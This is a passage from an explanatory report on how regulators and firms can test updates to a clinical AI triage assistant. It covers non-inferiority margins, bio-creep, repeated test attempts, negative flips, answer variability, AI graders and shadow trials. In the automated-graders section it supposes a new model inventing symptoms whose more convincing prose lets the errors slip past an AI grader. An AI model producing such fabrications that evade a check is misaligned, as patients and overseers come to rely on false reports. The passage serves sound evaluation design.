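That is the worst case, since an update that really lost two points would rarely pass. An update that is one point worse passes about 29% of the time with 785 cases and 80% of the time with 3,132. A larger test therefore doesn't help, because a one-point loss is within the margin. Comparing the update with the sandbox version solves the problem by limiting the total loss.

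Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be allowed to be slightly worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software. They used a five-point margin for both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the software correctly clears), and an update had to be better on at least one. They ran each simulation 50 times.

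In the first simulation, every proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. In the second, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. The table shows sensitivity at the end of each simulation.

| Policy | Rule for approving an update | Proposals slowly worsen | Proposals improve and worsen in turn |
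|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Approve none | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Approve all | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Compare with every approved version; limit the expected number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, with more attempts allowed after a proven improvement | 77.7% | 79.9% |

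Under Reset, the software approved about nine updates in the first simulation, and performance fell by seven points. Baseline prevented that decline but did badly in the second simulation, because an update could lose the earlier gains and still outperform the original. BAC and BABR did well in both, which supports comparing an update with the original and with later versions.

The stricter policies were slower to approve good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under BAC, 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% under Blind. The stricter policies also depended on a stable population. In a simulation where the better of two models kept changing over time, BAC ended at a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model without updates. Feng and colleagues suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years and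 an automatic policy for the updates in between.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) examined changing populations and confirmed that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same. This gives hospitals a reason to run both the old and new versions on recent patients, because the old version's score from two years ago may be too high or too low for today's patients.

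### Repeated attempts

A bad update can also pass by chance if the firm tests it enough times. A version exactly at the unacceptable limit has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test. If the firm tests it 12 times, with new cases each time, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%.

The same thing happens if the firm tests many candidates and releases whichever passes. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all the candidates were slightly too harmful, and each was tested with a 5% error limit. With 100 candidates, the firm released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error limit by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

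For the triage firm, dividing the 2.5% significance level among 12 attempts would raise the required sample from 785 urgent cases to about 1,375. The firm could keep the sample at 785 by comparing the 12 candidates on development data, picking one, and running the official test once.

The official cases must play no part in that choice. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured what happens when a team uses the same data to choose an update and to judge it. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on new data. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, the share was between 38% and 64%. Sunaryono's procedure, which separates the two uses of the data and requires a minimum gain, cut the overall share to at most 1.7%. On the 12 clinical tasks, which used past patient data, the share fell from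 20% to zero. These were fairly small statistical models, but a team makes the same mistake if it tries 50 prompts and judges the best one on the data it used to pick it.

### New errors behind an equal average

An updated system can match the old version's score and still fail patients whom the old version handled correctly. Suppose it escalates 940 of 1,000 urgent cases, as before, but misses 20 that the old version caught and catches 20 that it missed. The update passes the non-inferiority test, but nurses who have learned where the old version was weak may not think to check the 20 new failures.

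Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such a case a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, here 20 of 940, or 2.1%. They studied updates of open models such as Llama and Qwen. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved 121 to 296, depending on the update, and the new models failed on 17 to 40 of these. They also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would predict the flips, but no single sign worked best for every task or every update.

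The firm should therefore have doctors read all 20 flipped cases and check whether they have something in common, such as older patients who arrive confused. The firm and the regulator can agree beforehand on conditions that the assistant must not start to miss, such as a stroke with obvious signs. One new miss of this kind should stop the release until the firm has explained it.

Flips can also occur on inputs that the firm did not mean the update to affect. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, had developers declare in advance which inputs an update should affect, then counted the changed decisions on all other inputs. Most of their tests used multiple-choice questions. After medical and legal updates to their two main models, average accuracy outside the declared subject changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7% to 13% of the answers there switched between right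 and wrong. For subject or policy updates made with a common low-cost training method, only about 7% to 36% of all changed decisions were on the declared inputs.

This count requires only the outputs of both versions, not the correct answers, so a regulator could ask for it routinely. If the triage firm declares that an update concerns chest pain, it can report how many patients with other complaints would get a different decision. Usama and Qadir reduced unwanted changes by also training the new model to repeat the old one's decisions on other questions. Many updates trained this way met a 5% limit on unwanted changes in tests on a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled questions.

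### Answers that vary

A language model can give different answers to the same request even when it hasn't been updated. Servers process requests in groups, and a different grouping can alter tiny rounding errors in the calculation. When Usama and Qadir regrouped the requests to an unchanged model, 11% to 21% of its chat replies changed in substance. None of their updates could pass a limit on unwanted changes for open-ended chat.

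The firm should run the old version twice on the same cases before comparing it with the new one. If the old version changes its own decision on 1% of urgent cases, some of the apparent flips after an update will be noise. Running each flipped case several times on both versions will show which flips are real. Five runs on each of 200 cases show more reliably how the system handles those 200 patients, but they are not equivalent to 1,000 independent cases.

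### Old test cases and new ones

Stored test cases become less useful as developers learn what works on them, and Garcia and colleagues note that it is hard to trace whether a model was trained on them. The safest cases date from after the model's training cutoff. A firm can keep these in sealed batches, use each batch for one official decision, and then give it to the developers.

Most of the work in testing on new cases is having doctors judge them. If one patient in six is urgent, the firm needs about 4,710 patients to get 785 urgent ones. At five minutes each for three doctors, that is almost 1,180 hours of work. But if the two versions disagree on 4% of these patients, the doctors need to judge only about 188 of them, which takes 47 hours. In Balachandran's experiments, for updates that needed any labels, labelling a sample of the disagreements took a median of 327 labels, compared with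 2,906 for labelling cases at random.

This shortcut measures the change between versions and cannot reveal urgent patients whom both versions miss, so the firm still needs its monthly random sample. Balachandran also shows that an update can sometimes pass with no labels, because two versions that disagree on fewer than 2% of patients cannot differ by more than two percentage points in overall accuracy. The limit must be much lower for sensitivity, because if all the disagreements concerned urgent patients, 2% of all patients would be 12% of the urgent ones.

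### Automated graders

The triage score is easy to mark, but grading the written explanations requires reading them, and firms increasingly use another AI model to do this. Balachandran's guarantees do not cover this kind of grading.

Suppose both versions invent a symptom in 5% of their explanations, but the grader overlooks 10% of the old version's inventions and 20% of the new version's because the new version writes more convincingly. The grader will report error rates of 4.5% and 4.0%, falsely suggesting an improvement. To detect this, doctors have to mark a sample of explanations from both versions without knowing which version wrote each one. The firm should use the same grader for both versions and vary the order of their answers, because Garcia and colleagues warn that a grader's preference can depend on which answer comes first.

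A grader that helped choose an update should not also approve it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation. It notes that FDA's guidance on change plans sets no accuracy standard for AI graders, and that the agency's 2026 discussion paper does not specify what evidence such an update needs. It also reports that models from different families share some errors, so replacing the grader with one from another company may not be enough.

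### When stored cases are enough

A firm can re-test an updated system on stored cases alone if the update changes only how the system scores familiar inputs and the cases still resemble current patients. Otherwise, the firm needs to test the system alongside live work, for example in a shadow trial, where staff don't see the output.

| Update to the triage assistant | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
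| Retraining for the same inputs and users | Stored cases, including a recent batch | Only the scores change |
| New foundation model | Stored cases, then a shadow trial | Live notes contain abbreviations, gaps and delays that the stored cases may lack |
| New hospital record system | Shadow trial | The stored cases came through the old system |
| Rewritten explanations | Trial in which nurses see the output | The effect depends on whether nurses follow the advice |
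| Tool that orders blood tests | Shadow trial, then a trial in which a doctor confirms each order | A shadow order has no consequences, so it cannot show what happens next |

A hospital with 6,000 emergency patients a month, of whom 1,000 are urgent, could supply 785 urgent cases in about 24 days. That is a modest delay for a new foundation model but too long for a dangerous fault. If there is such a fault, the firm should switch off the affected function. Lenz notes that the FDA is still asking how large such trials should be.

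To test whether patients do better with the updated system, the firm may need a randomised trial, and the product may change again before the trial ends. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing patients from an earlier trial. When the old and new versions would have given a patient the same recommendation, that patient's result is also evidence about the new version. In three case studies, successive versions gave the same recommendation in 46% to 65% of cases, so a new trial could be much smaller. The method becomes unreliable if patients or treatments have changed since the first trial, and it carries over any bias in the old data.

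### The decision and the record

An inconclusive result should count as a failure, and the old version stays in use. If the old version is no longer available or safe, the regulator has to compare the new version with nurses working unaided. It may then reasonably accept an update that would have failed a comparison with the old version.

The record should identify both versions and the cases, and give the margin, the number of disagreements, the lower limit, the subgroup results and the doctors' findings on each new miss. It should also list every candidate that went through the official test and every failed attempt. Otherwise, a regulator cannot tell whether an update passed on the first attempt or after several failures.
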